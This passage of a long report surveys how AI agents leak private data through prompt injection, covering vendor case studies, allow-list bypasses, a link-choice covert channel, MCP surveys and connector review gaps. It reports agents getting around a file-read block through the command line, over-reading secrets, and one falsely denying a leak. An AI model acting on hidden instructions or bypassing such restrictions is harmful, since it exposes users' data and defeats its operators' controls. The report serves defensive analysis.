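This worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the product's automatic choice, exposed more documents because it searched for recent ones more thoroughly. The user could not easily spot the leak because Cowork's record of its actions did not display the contents of the message. The user had asked only for a review of the week's work, the kind of task people might schedule to run every Friday while they do something else.

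PromptArmor treated the leak as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and named no fix from Microsoft. Users had no setting to require approval for messages to themselves. As a workaround, PromptArmor suggested that administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. This would prevent the agent from obtaining the links, but people could open the affected files only in a browser. They could not download, print or sync them, or open them in applications such as Word and Excel. Companies would probably accept that for a few very sensitive folders, but not for the documents their employees edit every day.

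Microsoft did fix another Cowork flaw in August 2026. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, malicious code in a skill could get around the agent's network restrictions. The fix addressed a different path from the messages users receive from their own agent.

The exception to the approval rule completed the combination that allowed the leak. Someone reviewing only that exception would see an agent sending messages to its own user, which hardly looks like a way to send data out. To find the leak, the reviewer would also have to know that Teams and Outlook load outside images and that the agent can obtain download links that need no sign-in. Each behaviour has a sensible purpose, and in a company as large as Microsoft, different teams may well be responsible for them.

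### The limits of case reports

A single successful demonstration, even with invented private data, shows that data could leak from one version of a product under the settings the researchers used. The evidence is stronger when the vendor confirms the problem, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. The evidence for the Cowork leak comes mainly from PromptArmor's own trials.

Several accounts of one leak may also come from a single source. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information about EchoLeak, much of it from Aim, and did not reproduce the attack. Their analysis is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm Aim's findings, and their assessment of which defences would have stopped each step is theoretical.

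It is much harder to learn whether anyone used these paths to steal data. Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025 and included in GCVE, lists no exploitation. Microsoft's statement deserves some weight because the company runs the service and can examine its records. But outsiders can't check those records, and a victim might have noticed nothing. The EchoLeak email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email as a source. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have seen no trace.

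PromptArmor's five successes show that a finished attack worked reliably once the user had uploaded a hostile skill. But a demonstration like this doesn't measure how often leaks happen, because it doesn't count how many users upload such skills or how many attackers write them. Severity scores don't measure this either, since they describe how bad a flaw could be if someone exploited it.

Researchers also choose which products to test. Aim's team spent about three months studying Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the most widely used assistants. An obscure assistant with the same features might have no published leaks because nobody has studied it as closely. Researchers also have little reason to publish attacks that fail, so a list of successful attacks can't show what share of products would leak under the same effort.

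Commercial interests may also affect the choice. Aim Security, Invariant Labs and PromptArmor all sell security products or services, and demonstrating a leak from a famous product helps advertise them. This is a reason to be careful with their broader claims, though it doesn't make their demonstrations false. One such claim is Gruss's remark that every Fortune 500 company he knows is "terrified" of putting agents into production. To estimate how common the problem is, someone would have to test many products the same way and publish the failures along with the successes.

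## Why have products that restricted outbound traffic still leaked?

Willison thinks the outbound channel is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, because an agent that can't send data out can still do useful work with private files and strangers' text. Some companies have instead kept the channel and restricted it, often with an allow-list, a fixed list of destinations that an agent or its display may contact.

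Microsoft let Copilot load images only from an approved list of domains, but EchoLeak got data out through a service on that list. Salesforce, Anthropic and Google also limited where their agents could send requests, and Atlassian let customers turn off web search. Researchers still extracted data from each company's product.

### Two leaks from Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's agent for working with customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a form on their public websites, called Web-to-Lead, where anyone interested in a product can leave contact details, which are saved as a record in the company's customer database. When an employee later asks Agentforce about that record, text written by a stranger enters the agent's context.

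Noma Security disclosed a leak through this form, ForcedLeak, in September 2025. Hidden instructions in a submission made Agentforce add an image to its answer, and the image's address contained the email addresses of sales leads. To prevent this kind of leak, Salesforce had set its pages to load images only from listed domains, but it had let one of those domains expire without removing it from the list. Willison recounts that the researchers registered the domain and received the data on their server.

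The list recorded a domain name that Salesforce assumed it would continue to control. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma's warning that an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control". According to SecurityWeek, the attack would also likely have gone unnoticed because the traffic would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and corrected the browser's list. From 8 September 2025 it also enforced an allow-list, called Trusted URLs, for web addresses in its agents' output. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that when an answer appears in the Salesforce web app, the software replaces any address outside the list with a placeholder. It also replaces addresses inside formatting code, so the browser never receives an untrusted image address to request. Salesforce said the change would "ensure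 no malicious links are called or generated" (The Hacker News, 2025).

In August 2025, Salesforce had also begun requiring users to confirm more of the agent's actions. These include cancelling orders, resetting passwords and updating customers' contact details, according to its *Security Advisories*.

Less than nine months after the new allow-list took effect, Zenity Labs told Salesforce about SalesBleed, an attack that used the same public form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack got past the Trusted URLs filter by hiding data in domain-name lookups. The agent leaked company names and deal sizes. This kind of filter protects users only if it recognises all text that could cause an outside request, and this one missed some.

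*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) describes how the leak could be triggered without a click, through a displayed image or Slack's link previews. Zenity also found that the agent could post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels under Agentforce's name, because some Slack actions did not require user confirmation. Salesforce fixed the filter in August 2026, and by 21 September it also required confirmation before the agent posted to Slack.

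These may not be the only such leaks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) lists another Agentforce flaw that exposed company data through public forms. Capsule Security found the flaw, and Salesforce patched it.

After ForcedLeak, Salesforce mainly restricted outbound traffic. The agent could still query customer records while reading strangers' submissions, so one gap in the filter was enough to restore the whole trifecta. In Zenity's tests, the agent that handled leads could also read the company's accounts. If Salesforce had given it access only to the new lead, the same gap would have exposed little more than the stranger's own submission. But employees then couldn't have asked the agent whether a new lead works for an existing customer.

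### Permitted sites that anyone can use

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work on a user's files. By default, it can contact only a short list of domains, which Anthropic chose partly to prevent data theft. In January 2026, PromptArmor found that the list included Anthropic's API, where any customer can store files. An attacker's instructions could therefore make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

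Anthropic presumably regarded its own service as the safest possible destination. But a domain only identifies who runs a server, and thousands of unrelated customers may have accounts on it. A stricter rule would allow uploads only to the user's own account, which requires software that checks the credentials in a request as well as its destination.

Anthropic had some warning, because Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already shown data leaving through the same file service from the environment where Claude runs code. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reported that Anthropic's advice at the time was to monitor the feature or disable access. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes data leaving by the same route from an ordinary Claude chat with no connectors, where the user's past conversations were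 at risk. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reported that when Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the flaw that let the hostile instructions in but was still working on the others.

Google made a similar mistake with a site it didn't own. Its coding tool, Antigravity, includes an agent that operates a web browser. In November 2025, PromptArmor found that the browser's default allow-list included a public site that records web requests. Developers use such sites to check what their programs send, but anyone can create an address there and read whatever arrives, so an attacker can use the site to receive stolen data. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a web page disguised as a technical guide made the agent collect the user's code and cloud credentials and send them to the site.

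Google already knew that Antigravity could leak data. Willison notes that Google's page for security researchers listed data theft through prompt injection as a "known issue" that the company was working to fix. Google's bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws, gave no reward for reports of known issues. Another researcher said he or she had reported a leak through images and Google had classed it as intended behaviour.

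A company can reasonably refuse to pay for the same discovery repeatedly. Publishing the list also warns careful users about the danger, though few are likely to read a page meant for bug hunters. But the policy gives researchers less reason to look for variants, and users still had the leaking product in the meantime. Willison advised users to give coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, to limit what a thief could gain.

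A permitted service can also pass data on. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an agent using Anthropic's now-deprecated Slack MCP server could post links that leaked private data when Slack fetched previews of them. The agent contacted only Slack, which then contacted the attacker's server, much as Microsoft's Teams service did in EchoLeak. Allow-listing a service that fetches any address on request therefore lets the agent send data to any site on the internet.

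### Controls that missed a tool

Atlassian's agent, Rovo, works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. An administrator can turn off web search for a whole organisation. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that turning it off removed the search tool but left the tool for opening search results. Rovo could still use that tool to open any address, including one it had built from private data.

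In the demonstration, a user uploaded a guide to organising tasks and asked Rovo to tidy the team's tickets. The guide contained hidden instructions, and Rovo sent tickets and documents to an outside website without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only the suggested changes to the tickets. Data from connected services could have leaked the same way.

An administrator might turn off web search for reasons unrelated to security, such as keeping answers based on the company's own documents, but would still reasonably expect Rovo to stop contacting outside websites. Atlassian had named the setting after a feature that users recognise, but a different tool could still contact those sites. Rovo also displayed images from outside addresses, so data might still have leaked with both web tools removed.

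PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, then did not answer further messages for more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

Antigravity had the same kind of gap in its restrictions on reading. By default, it blocked Gemini, the model running it, from opening files that a project excluded from its shared code. Developers often keep passwords in these files. When Gemini couldn't open the credentials file with the ordinary reading tools, it read the file through the command line, where the restriction didn't apply. A more capable model may be better at finding such gaps, since working around obstacles is part of what makes it useful for programming.

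Sometimes the restriction doesn't work as described. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways for an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the isolated environment where that code runs, but the block did not work, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Microsoft fixed the three paths between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

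### How a choice of links carries information

Anthropic designed Claude's web fetch tool, which opens web pages, to guard against data theft. When it offered the tool to developers in September 2025, it warned them about using it where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted input (Willison, 2025). Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or the companion search tool had returned it. Ordinary software enforced this rule, so hostile text could not get around it by persuading the model. If an attacker told Claude to add the user's secrets to a web address and open it, the software would block the request because neither the user nor the search tool had supplied that address.

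Claude was also permitted to open links on pages it had already fetched. This let it browse the web as people do, but it also let whoever wrote a page choose which addresses Claude could visit next. In July 2026, Ayush Paul described a website that used such links to steal data. Its links stood for letters, and a false explanation on the site persuaded Claude to spell out details about its user by following one link after another. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had in its memory of earlier conversations.

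Every address Claude opened already existed on Paul's site, and none contained anything Claude had written. The information was in which link it chose.

Suppose a page has *n* links and its owner can see which one the agent follows. Each choice can carry up to log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two links is enough to convey the answer to one yes-or-no question. After *k* choices there are *n*ᵏ possible sequences, which can carry up to *k* × log₂ *n* bits. The amount is lower if some links are more likely to be followed than others, or if the attacker cannot observe every request.

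| Links per page | Bits per choice | Choices to send a nine-digit number | Choices to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 30 | 128 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 7 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3 | 13 |

A rule that limits an agent to known addresses slows theft, but it doesn't by itself limit how much the agent can reveal. An agent that can write 1,000 characters of its own into an address, using an alphabet of 64 symbols, can send 6,000 bits in one request. If it could only choose among 26 known links, it would need 1,277 requests to send as much. That makes a long contract harder to steal but does little to protect a password or a name.

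A product could also limit how many links an agent follows in a session, much as Lampson suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry. If each page has 26 links, the agent would have to stop after following six to keep a nine-digit number from leaking in full. Many ordinary research tasks need more pages than that, and part of the number might still be useful to a thief.

Anthropic instead removed the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. An attacker's page can no longer supply the links Claude chooses from. The fix also makes the tool less convenient, since Claude can't go from a manual's table of contents to a chapter unless the user supplies the chapter's address or a search finds it.

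An attacker who got several pages into the same search results could still learn a few bits each time from which one Claude opened, though this would be hard to arrange. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb argues that Anthropic closed one channel but the condition that created it remains, because even a tool that can only retrieve pages sends information out.

### What a sound restriction has to cover

A restriction on outbound traffic has to apply to everything that can make a request because of the agent's output. That includes its tools, the environment where it runs code, the window that displays its answers and any application that receives its messages. Atlassian's setting applied to one tool, while Salesforce's filter worked on text and depended on recognising every dangerous address. Blocking traffic at the network and permitting particular requests is safer than searching the agent's output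 for bad ones, but a company can block traffic only on systems it controls. It can't block the request that Slack's servers make to preview a link, so it has to keep the agent from posting the link or turn previews off.

The restriction also has to account for who can receive data at each destination it permits. Checking only the domain is not enough if strangers can open accounts there or read what others send. Domains can also change owners, so someone has to review old entries in the list of permitted destinations and remove those that nobody needs.

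Checking where each full address came from helps with sites that aren't on the list. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, offers customers a policy that keeps a link in an answer if the user supplied it, a trusted tool returned it or its domain is trusted. The policy distinguishes links that the model invented from real links that came from an untrusted source. A similar check on an agent's web requests would have stopped Rovo from opening the address it composed and Claude from following the links on Paul's site. But the exemption for trusted domains would have let Antigravity's agent send credentials to the request-logging site.

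Finally, the restriction has to limit how many choices an attacker can offer the agent and observe. No product is likely to reduce that number to zero while its agent can still use the web. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to limit outbound requests, goes further than most. Data that must not leak even slowly is safer if it is kept out of any session that includes text from strangers.

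Companies often weaken these restrictions to make a feature work. When Salesforce introduced Trusted URLs, administrators had to list every outside domain their agents used or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An administrator has good reason to list too many domains, because users will complain about broken links if one is missing, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

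Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, which explains how to finish connecting a source such as Google Drive, gives the whole Google Docs domain as an example of a trusted URL. That domain hosts a customer's own documents along with documents that anyone with a Google account can create, so trusting it also lets the agent show employees links to a stranger's document. PromptArmor advises against broad entries that cover sites where the public can post material, and suggests blocking images from a permitted domain unless users need them.

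A new allow-list entry can therefore widen an agent's scope by letting it send data to anyone who can receive it at that destination. For the example agent described earlier, an entry that opens a third way out raises the number of possible leak paths from 40 to 60, even though the agent gains no new tool or connector.

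## How common are these combinations, and have attackers used them?

Surveys of MCP servers give a better idea of how widespread the combination is than individual leaks can, because they examine hundreds of connectors in the same way, including many that nobody has tried to attack.

### What surveys of MCP servers count

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list. They looked for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data, or send data out. These three roles in a leak closely match the parts of the lethal trifecta.

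A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and inputs, and three reviewers checked the results. This left 5,666 tools that might play at least one role. The researchers then ran these tools in a real application, with fake secrets planted where possible, to see whether each could do what its description suggested. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the full set. Of the servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool.

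Zhao and colleagues count a tool as "exploitable" even if it has no flaw. A tool that fetches web pages qualifies because an attack could use it to bring in hostile text. The 27.2% is therefore the share of servers that could supply at least one part of a leak.

The true share may be higher because the researchers couldn't test some tools. About 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated setups or did not run reliably. An untested tool might still work well for a company that pays for the service behind it.

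Different kinds of servers tend to fill different roles:

| Role | Servers | Kind with the most such servers | Kind with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 128 | Information retrieval (36) | Social media (28%) |
| Reads private data | 155 | Development and testing (32) | Development and testing (29%) |
| Sends data out | 96 | Communication and email (20) | Communication and email (37%) |

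Development tools rank high for private data because they often read configuration files and logs, which may contain passwords. Servers that run commands can fill all three roles for an attacker, since a command can download a page, open a file or upload one.

Only two servers had confirmed tools for all three roles, and nearly all the rest had tools for just one. But users can install several servers. If someone picked five at random from this sample, the chance of covering all three roles would be about 5%. With ten it would be 21%, and with twenty, 60%. Real users don't choose at random, and someone who wants an agent to research a topic and email the results will pick servers that work together. The application itself may also fill a role. A coding agent, for example, can usually read local files before its user installs anything.

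The count of two is probably too low. Among the 54 communication and email servers, Zhao and colleagues found nine that could read private data but only three that could bring in outside text. A server that reads a mailbox does both, because a mailbox contains private data and messages from outsiders. Some of the nine may read only contacts or internal chats, but most probably don't.

None of these figures measures how many people have installed a dangerous combination. Of the 370 servers, 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, which suggests that developers were interested in them, but stars don't show which servers were used together. A combination with all three parts also doesn't always leak data. Zhao and colleagues built ten combinations from mostly popular tools, turned off approval prompts, and tried to attack each combination ten times. Nine leaked data at least once, but only 36 of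 the 100 attempts succeeded. In a separate test of one combination, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed to.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) measured a different problem, MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Four scans in July 2026 found about 640 of these servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them. Of those tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant an application limited access to an account, though some used fixed keys or other credentials. In one scan, 106 of 464 servers offered tools without requiring any credential. Across the roughly 640 servers, 687 tools appeared able to run commands on the host machine without access controls.

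A stranger can attack such a server directly, without misleading an agent. Padilla deliberately excluded servers that run on a user's own computer and attacks in which a hostile document causes an agent to misuse a legitimate tool. The 91.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many agents have the lethal trifecta. A server with excellent authentication can still give an agent all three parts, as GitHub's did.

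The survey also covers a small and unstable part of the ecosystem. A May 2026 estimate put the number of public MCP endpoints above 21,000. Padilla confirmed 464 servers on 21 July, but 193 of them had disappeared three days later. Many of them may have been experiments with no private data behind them. Servers that remain online can also change their tools after a user has approved them, so any survey soon goes out of date.

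### Hidden instructions on the public web

Attackers can exploit these combinations only if they place instructions where agents will read them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed such attacks, 9,676 pages remained, or about one in 124,000 of the addresses searched.

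They found 15,387 injected instructions, including results from two other search services. Most came from the websites' owners rather than from outsiders who had slipped text in. About 8,900 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Around 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,100 tried to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. A site owner who hides a message telling AI systems to write random numbers is probably annoyed about scraping, and has nothing to gain from a visitor's files.

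Only 13 of the instructions were meant to obtain data. Nine were aimed at the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four at other secrets.

This is good evidence that crude attempts at data theft were rare on the public web in late 2025, but much weaker evidence about data theft in general. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed instructions written as plausible business messages, the kind OpenAI considers most effective. An attacker who wants one company's merger plans needs to send only one email, and a web crawl doesn't cover private email or uploaded documents, which carried the hostile text in several of the leaks described earlier.

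The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found also seldom worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models were asked to summarise web pages containing the instructions. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept some of its structure, which helps a model tell a heading or a comment from the main text. However, the trials tested only the narrow task of summarising, and did not measure whether an agent with access to files would send those files anywhere.

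### Attempts outside research

By July 2026, some attackers were using hidden instructions to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a website posing as documentation for a programming library told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell agents to treat it as the real DeBank site. In both campaigns, the attackers also manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages.

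Zscaler tested its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. Two other models classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no genuine site to compare it with. Attackers had put the sites online, so the attempts were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's test environment, and Mascellino reports no victims.

Neither campaign tried to steal private data. The payment scam needs an agent that reads web pages and can spend money, so reviewers who check only for the lethal trifecta could miss it. They would probably catch it with Meta's Rule of Two, because a wallet is a sensitive system and a payment changes something outside the model.

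Criminals also appear to be preparing for more attacks. In July, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against agents.

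A malicious toolset can supply both the hostile text and a way to send data out, as the weather server built by Croce and South did, so the user's other tools need only supply the private data. Counts of malicious toolsets measure what attackers offer, but not how many people installed one or how many of those people lost anything.

The clearest recent attempt to obtain data came from a large company. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool when ordinary requests began to return instructions for the agent. The agent was told to provide the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and its own task, instructions and permitted tools. None of this information was needed for the developer's requests.

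On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged sending such prompts. It said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would no longer deliver such measures as prompts. This explanation doesn't quite fit the developer's tests, in which a single request could produce the response if it carried the tool's exact identifier. The account or computer might already have been flagged for earlier heavy use, but that remains unclear.

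The attempt is therefore well established, but it is not clear that any data was lost. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any other agent had done so. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

This case also shows that "untrusted input" has to include responses from suppliers the developer has chosen. The text came from someone other than the user or the agent's operator, and it contained requests for things the user had no reason to give. A team might well have classed the response as trusted, because the developer had chosen Alibaba Cloud, installed its official tool and received the response over a properly authenticated connection. A coding agent that can read local settings and make web requests could have complied with the requests.

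### Leaks without an attacker

Agents have also exposed private data when nobody was trying to steal it. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents had published internal screenshots from more than 300 organisations. Some showed billing records. Unlike the attempts by criminals, this was a confirmed exposure of real companies' data.

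Another leak came from a feature meant to reduce approval prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a developer approve a command and choose not to be asked again. It saves that choice in a settings file on the developer's computer. If an approved command contains a password, the password can end up in the file, and the developer may later publish the file with the rest of the project.

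The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for such secrets and found 2,539, including database passwords and access keys, in 1,994 repositories (Smith, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, 2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a breakdown that adds up to 2,282, with 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 in other places, such as shared settings, older versions of projects and saved conversations with agents. These counts don't show whether anyone used the secrets, and some may have expired before Apiiro found them.

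Whoever designed the "don't ask again" feature was probably thinking about how often to interrupt developers. But the feature also created a place to store private data, in a folder that developers routinely share.

A third accident began when a coding agent read more than it needed. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reported in November that the agent had exposed production passwords and access tokens for a human resources system during routine code review. When it couldn't find a configuration file, it read all the computer's environment variables, which are shared settings where developers often keep passwords. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

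Such a leak may happen without the agent sending a message to anyone. If the model runs on a provider's servers, whatever the agent reads goes there as part of its context, and the passwords may also remain in logs and saved conversations. The article says the agent admitted the leak, but an agent's own account is weak evidence of whether a leak happened. In Check Point Research's demonstration, ChatGPT's denial was false.

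None of these accidents required hostile instructions, so keeping strangers' text away from the agents would not have helped. The screenshots and the Claude Code secrets became public because private data reached an outbound channel, in these cases a public repository. The configuration accident required only an agent with broad access to private data, running in a system that passed on or kept what the agent read.

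*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents spread secrets in this way. The researchers gave five models 147 tasks that used files, databases, browsers and other tools. They planted fake credentials in the data, then searched the agents' later actions for them. Every server was trustworthy, and nobody tried to mislead the agents.

They separated tasks that required copying the credentials from tasks that did not. An agent told to copy a whole folder has to copy the passwords in it, but an agent told to write a report on the folder can leave them out. When copying the credentials was not required, the models still passed them across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs, depending on the model. The boundary might lie between two services or just between two folders, so many of these transfers would have put a password where more people could read it without exposing it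 to outsiders. Several of the GitHub leaks seem to have started this way.

The data's route mattered more than the choice of model. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero for some routes to 74.4% for the worst, and the problem occurred mostly in tasks that moved information out of a browser. For example, an agent asked to save what it sees on an administrator's page may save the access keys displayed there.

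Clear instructions reduced the rate substantially, to 0.3% in the best case, but general reminders to be careful had little effect. Instructions are likely to work better against accidents than against attacks, because in an accident no hostile text contradicts the instructions.

The large numbers of accidental leaks don't prove that accidents are more common than successful attacks, because accidents are easier to count. Apiiro could search public repositories for leaked passwords, but nobody can check an attacker's private server for stolen files.

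These leaks show why it matters that the Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only its owner's files and publishes to a public repository has two of the three properties, so the rule allows it to work unsupervised. To prevent such leaks, a team would have to keep passwords out of the files the agent reads, or require a check of anything the agent is about to publish.

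## Why does the combination escape review?

A dangerous combination can pass review even when someone has checked every part of it. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of an agent with connectors for Confluence, where staff keep internal articles, and Zendesk, where they answer support tickets. Someone reviewing each connector separately would find that the first lets the agent read articles the employee can already open, and the second lets it read and reply to customers' tickets, as support staff do. With both enabled, a customer could file a ticket containing hidden instructions, and the agent might paste a confidential article into its reply.

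### One connector at a time

Dartmouth College reviews each connector before anyone there may use it with Claude. It warns that a connector could let data leave without the user fully realising it, but it evaluates each one "on its own merits". Once the college has approved an app, other people can install it without further review unless the app's scope changes. If an employee who already uses Confluence installs Zendesk, that changes what the agent could leak but not the scope of either app, so the rule wouldn't require anyone to review the two together.

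Harvard's *AI Connectors* lists the connectors that people at the university may use with each AI tool. The IT department first checks each connector's security, privacy and contractual protections. One tool has 12 approved connectors, including Gmail, GitHub and Google Drive. Those 12 form 66 pairs, and a reviewer who spent two weeks on each pair would need two and a half years.

Recording which parts of the trifecta each connector supplies would be quicker. PromptArmor did this for nine common connectors, from email to customer records, and found that every one can bring in outsiders' text, expose private data and take some action in another system. Some of those actions couldn't carry data to an attacker, since an edit to an internal page stays inside the company. But a reviewer who asked about all three would often find the whole combination in a single connector. Some reviews may therefore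 miss it because they focus on other matters, such as how a vendor stores data, as well as because they examine connectors one at a time.

The product may also supply parts of the combination before anyone adds a connector, for example through built-in web search. A reviewer who knows the connector well but not the product could miss these parts.

Reviews organised by vendor leave another gap. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to pass requests to a second AI service. When an employee searches meeting recordings through Zoom's connector, for example, Zoom may send the query to any of twelve subcontractors, which the employer may not have assessed when it approved Zoom. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP is "not a product an organization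 buys or a vendor it evaluates". If a company starts a review only when it buys something, it may never review the layer that joins the connectors.

### Parts with different owners

Suppose the agent with Confluence and Zendesk leaks an article. Everyone involved made a reasonable decision about one part: one company built the agent, others made the connectors, an administrator enabled both, and an employee used them in the same conversation.

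Connector makers can describe their own connectors well. LaunchNotes, which makes software for announcing product updates, tells administrators in its approval guide that its connector returns "content your readers wrote". This gives reviewers the information they need about untrusted input, but LaunchNotes can't know whether a customer's agent also reads payroll files.

Anthropic's course for administrators divides the decision to use a connector into three "gates". An owner of the company's Claude account decides whether to offer the connector and which groups get it, and each employee decides whether to connect an account. The course also suggests that whoever is responsible for data risk should approve any connector that can write. This makes a named person responsible for approval, but it assumes that reading is less risky than writing. In PromptArmor's example, the risk owner would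 probably see the request to let the agent reply in Zendesk, but might never see the request for Confluence, because the agent only reads from it.

Companies that use ChatGPT with Microsoft services may split one approval between two people. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, a ChatGPT administrator chooses which permissions to request, and an administrator of Microsoft Entra, which manages the company's accounts, grants them. On the confirmation screen, the Entra administrator can accept the whole request or cancel it, but can't refuse individual permissions.

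Ownership is unclear even among teams at the same company. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One worked on a system "built by different teams and aggregated", where it was hard to tell who was responsible when an action failed. Another team had to look for workarounds for a vulnerability in a tool its agent depended on, because the tool's makers did not consider the vulnerability a priority.

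Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports similar findings from a larger survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owned AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. These answers concern who monitors an agent after its release, so they are only indirect evidence about who approves it.

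### Connectors that change after approval

An approval can also go out of date. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the two products' connectors for six weeks, from May to the end of June 2026, and found that 931 of 2,517 (37%) had changed in some way.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
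| Tools that began to accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model instructions | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the network endpoints they use | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |
| Single tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |
| Connectors that gained new places to display output | 8 |

Between May and July, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from three to ten, and the number labeled "destructive" rose from zero to four. The connector also began giving the model instructions. Anyone who approved it in May had examined only a third of the tools it offered by July. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, and the new ones could invite people to channels and edit messages. Google Drive's connector gained tools for sharing files, which might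 give an agent a new outbound channel.

Of the 21 read-only connectors that gained write tools, 16 were for ChatGPT and five for Claude. Some of the new tools could send messages such as emails. These 21 are less than 1% of the connectors tracked, and perhaps 1% to 2% of the read-only ones, since roughly half of all connectors could already write. So a reviewer who approved a connector because it could only read would usually still have been right six weeks later. But the exceptions matter a great deal if the agent already has access to private data and reads untrusted input.

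Connectors can give the model these instructions because OpenAI added a field to ChatGPT that lets a connector's maker write directly into the model's context. Within weeks, 283 connectors used it, most of them to help the agent use the connector properly. Aleph's connector tells the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool returns poor results, and PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with. An administrator who approved one of these connectors before the field was added did so before its maker could give the model such instructions.

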